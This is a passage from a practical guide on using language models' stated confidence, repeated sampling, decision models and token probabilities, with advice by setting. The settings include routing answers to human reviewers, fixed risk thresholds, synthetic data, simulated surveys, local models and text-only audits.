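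A developer's measurements apply to only one version of the model. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October and again on 24 November, and recommends other model names for finished products. An application that used "chat-latest" with a correction curve fitted in early October would be applying that curve to a different model by December. The developer should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun the labelled questions after each change.

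A program also has to find the number in the reply. Developers often force the model to answer through a tool call, a reply with named fields that software can read. Fable 5.1 no longer accepts forced calls. Anthropic instead recommends naming the tool in the instructions and switching on a strict format, but the model may still answer without the tool, so the application needs a rule for replies with no number.

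### One prompt for several providers

Text-only methods suit an application that switches between providers, because every chat model accepts a prompt. Sampling settings are less portable. LiteLLM's notes describe an error when someone sends a custom temperature to Fable 5.1, whereas OpenRouter, another gateway, ignores the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Ignoring it is worse for anyone comparing models, because a researcher could raise the temperature for all of them, see variety increase in one but not another, and wrongly conclude that the second model doesn't respond to temperature.

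Asking for several candidates in the prompt avoids this. Stated confidences still aren't comparable between models, so a rule such as "use the most confident model's answer" would favour the most overconfident model.

### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Several companies now sell decision models for this purpose. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* describes using probabilities to send results to an automated action, a human reviewer or a fallback. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at Box, a document-storage company, who reports that the Decisions API routed insurance certificates about five times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. Box tested only 30 certificates, too few to detect even a fairly large difference in accuracy. It sends the less certain cases to reviewers.

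A small example shows why the threshold matters. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, wrote 20 support tickets, labelled ten as billing, and had Google's Gemini Decision 1 estimate the probability that each was about billing. Eight of the ten scored above 0.77. The other two were a question about extra users on a full plan, at 0.415, and a finance team's request for last year's statements, at 0.406. A threshold of 0.5 would send both to the wrong queue, while 0.35 would identify all ten. Levin's company sells the database software used in the example, and Levin presents the 20 tickets only as an illustration. The advice for setting a real threshold is to label at least 100 to 150 cases of each answer.

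Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from a software agent that handles apartment rentals. People had marked which logs contained a mistake. A model had to flag at least 80% of the logs with mistakes (recall), and at least 80% of the logs it flagged had to contain one (precision). Three of the six could meet both requirements: Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions. Saha warns against keeping the default threshold of 0.5, because a model that gives every faulty log 0.40 and every sound one 0.10 would flag nothing at that threshold, even though it separates the two perfectly.

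These results need a margin of error. If 50 of the logs contained mistakes and a model caught 40, its recall would be 80% with a standard error of about 6 points, so the true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. A threshold also performs better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. Saha therefore suggests choosing it on four fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth has been used for testing.

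All of this advice applies just as well to a percentage that a chat model writes as to a number from a decision model. Chat models tend to use fewer distinct values, though, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

### Decisions with a fixed risk threshold

Sometimes the acceptable risk comes first and the threshold has to meet it. Suppose a check by an employee costs $2 and always finds the error, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $40. Sending an answer unchecked is cheaper when

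chance of error × $40 < $2

that is, when the chance of error is below 5%. A threshold of 95% stated confidence achieves this only if the 95% is accurate.

The company can check a random sample of the answers above the threshold. The 3/n rule for answers that never appear in repeated runs also applies to errors that never appear in the sample, so about 60 correct answers with no errors are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Similar evidence for a rate below 1% takes about 300 correct answers, and for a rate below 1 in 10,000 it takes about 30,000.

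Stated confidence is therefore practical where a few percent of errors are tolerable and labels are cheap. If the risk limit is one in 10,000, as it might be for a medical dose, few organisations could collect enough checked cases to justify any threshold, and they would have to collect them again whenever the model changed. In such a setting, the model's stated confidence can help to prioritise cases for human review, but it shouldn't be used to exempt any case from review.

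### High-volume services and fast replies

A service that has to reply within a fraction of a second doesn't have time to generate five candidates, and at high volume, making twenty calls per request becomes expensive. On Luna, a million requests like those in the cost table would cost $3,000 with twenty calls each, compared with $150 with one call each.

Decision models fit better if the possible answers are known in advance. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that the API is up to ten times as fast as GPT-6 Luna through the ordinary interface. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, gives the API's price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and Jev's as 4.2 cents. A million 500-token messages would cost $50 with OpenAI's API and $21 with Jev.

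The Decisions API accepts up to 400 questions per request. Putting related questions in one request didn't make Jev's answers more coherent, so the answers may not be consistent with each other.

For free-text replies, the affordable option is to ask the model for its confidence with every answer and make repeated calls only when that confidence is low. If 5% of a million requests need 20 further calls each, that adds a million calls and roughly doubles the bill. This method doesn't catch errors stated with high confidence, because those answers are never checked with repeated calls.

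### Ideas and synthetic data

Asking for several candidates suits brainstorming, because the user reads all of them, and synthetic data generation, because the program keeps all of them. Each response costs about the same as one from a direct call, or less. Synthetic data is also usually not urgent, and OpenAI charges 30% less per token if a developer accepts a two-hour window for the reply, or 40% less for an eight-hour window.

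For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers about how they deal with variation in model output. Five generated datasets by repeatedly sending one open-ended prompt, such as a request for a film review, and uniform results were a serious problem. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a short biography of an invented historical figure. Most of the figures are called Elara, and most of the biographies share a sentence structure.

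Participants often looked at five to ten outputs to judge a prompt. Ten outputs are enough to notice the repeated name Elara, but an unwanted pattern that occurs in 10% of outputs has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. One participant wanted to see more outputs but found them expensive to generate and hard to make sense of.

Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges many outputs into one diagram of shared and diverging phrases, and tested it with online participants. The diagram worked better for judging which of two sets was more varied, but a plain list of the texts worked better for spotting specific differences. A researcher who generates data would do well to combine both approaches, using a program to count repeated phrases and having a person read a random sample.

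It also helps to decide in advance what should vary. One participant described stories with many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar. A diversity score based on overall meaning might be high for these stories, even though a model trained on them would learn to name every boy Joe. For features like names, places and ages, a program can draw values from a list and put them in the prompt, which gives exact control over their frequencies. VS is more useful for features that are hard to list, such as plots.

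### Simulated surveys

In Jang and colleagues' test, asking the model once for the percentages estimated the overall split of opinion more accurately than simulating a hundred respondents. It also takes about a hundredth as many calls.

The percentages for separate questions don't show how the answers overlap. If 60% of people support one policy and 50% support another, the share who support both could be anything from 10% to 50%. A researcher who needs the overlap can ask the model for the percentages of all four combinations in one prompt, and a program can then draw simulated respondents from that table. The table needs to be checked separately against real data, since a model's estimates may be accurate for each question but wrong about the overlap.

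If a real survey of the same population exists, the researcher can compare the model's answers with it on a few questions before relying on the model for others. If none exists, simulated answers can still help find badly worded questions before fieldwork, but they are a poor basis for reporting what people think.

### Small models on local hardware

Some users run a small model on their own computer to save money or keep data private. By contrast, Fable 5.1 customers must agree to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Local users have the most access to the model, including its token probabilities, so they have the least need for text-only methods. These methods also work worst for them. The small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested were badly overconfident in the probabilities they stated on hard questions, while their token probabilities were better calibrated. A 1.5-billion-parameter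 model mostly failed to produce a usable VS list.

For someone running a model locally, it usually makes more sense to read the logits. To classify a message as "billing" or "other", for example, the program compares the probabilities of those two words as the next token, which takes one step of the generation loop. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) makes a similar case for decision models, because a system that only has to choose a team for a complaint doesn't need generated text. For more varied writing, a local user can raise the temperature or use the base model, and needs a VS prompt only if those produce too much nonsense.

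### Audits with text-only access

An outside auditor may have no more access than an ordinary customer. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little for a rigorous audit. With the weights, an auditor can search for harmful prompts far more efficiently, examine the network's internal activity, and fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents about how the company trained and tested the model.

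The limits of text-only testing support them. However many times a model behaves well on one prompt, an untested prompt might trigger the bad behaviour every time. The model's own account of its behaviour is little help, because the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests predicted their own behaviour poorly.

Text-only audits don't put the weights at risk of theft, and people can carry them out without the company's permission. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, in the ordinary ChatGPT window, before there was a programming interface. A failure found this way is real, and customers could meet it too. But such an audit can't certify that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and for that purpose Casper and colleagues have the better argument. To reduce the risk of theft, they propose that auditors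 work under technical, physical and legal safeguards.

Token probabilities would be a useful middle level of access. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the leak that worries providers also lets customers detect when a company has changed a model without telling them. An auditor who sees only text has to compare how often a behaviour occurs in each version. If an update raises the rate of some bad behaviour from 5% to 10%, the auditor needs about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

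European rules now provide for access to more than a model's text in some cases. Under the chapter on the most capable models in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign should give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include logits, internal activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and companies largely choose their own outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act separately lets the European Commission request access to a model, including source code, to run its own evaluations. Neither the code nor the Act gives independent researchers a general right to more than text, so many audits will still use the methods described here.

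### Methods and first checks by setting

| Setting | Suitable method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Application on a closed model | Stated confidence, with repeated runs for important answers | How often answers at each stated value are right, for this model version |
| One prompt across providers | Variety and confidence requested in the prompt | Separate results for each model, and whether any interface ignores a setting |
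| Ideas and synthetic data | A plain list for short answers, VS for longer texts | Repetition in the features that matter, such as names or plots |
| Survey simulation | One request for the percentages, with a program making any draws | A real survey of the same population |
| Routing to a person | A decision model or stated confidence, with a tuned threshold | Whether wrong answers get lower numbers than right ones |
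| Fixed risk threshold | The same, plus random checks above the threshold | Whether enough labelled cases exist for the required error rate |
| Fast or high-volume service | A decision model, or one answer with a stated confidence | Whether the possible answers are known in advance |
| Small local model | Token probabilities | Whether the model can follow the requested format at all |
| Text-only audit | Repeated runs over many different prompts | Whether the aim is to find failures or to certify their absence |
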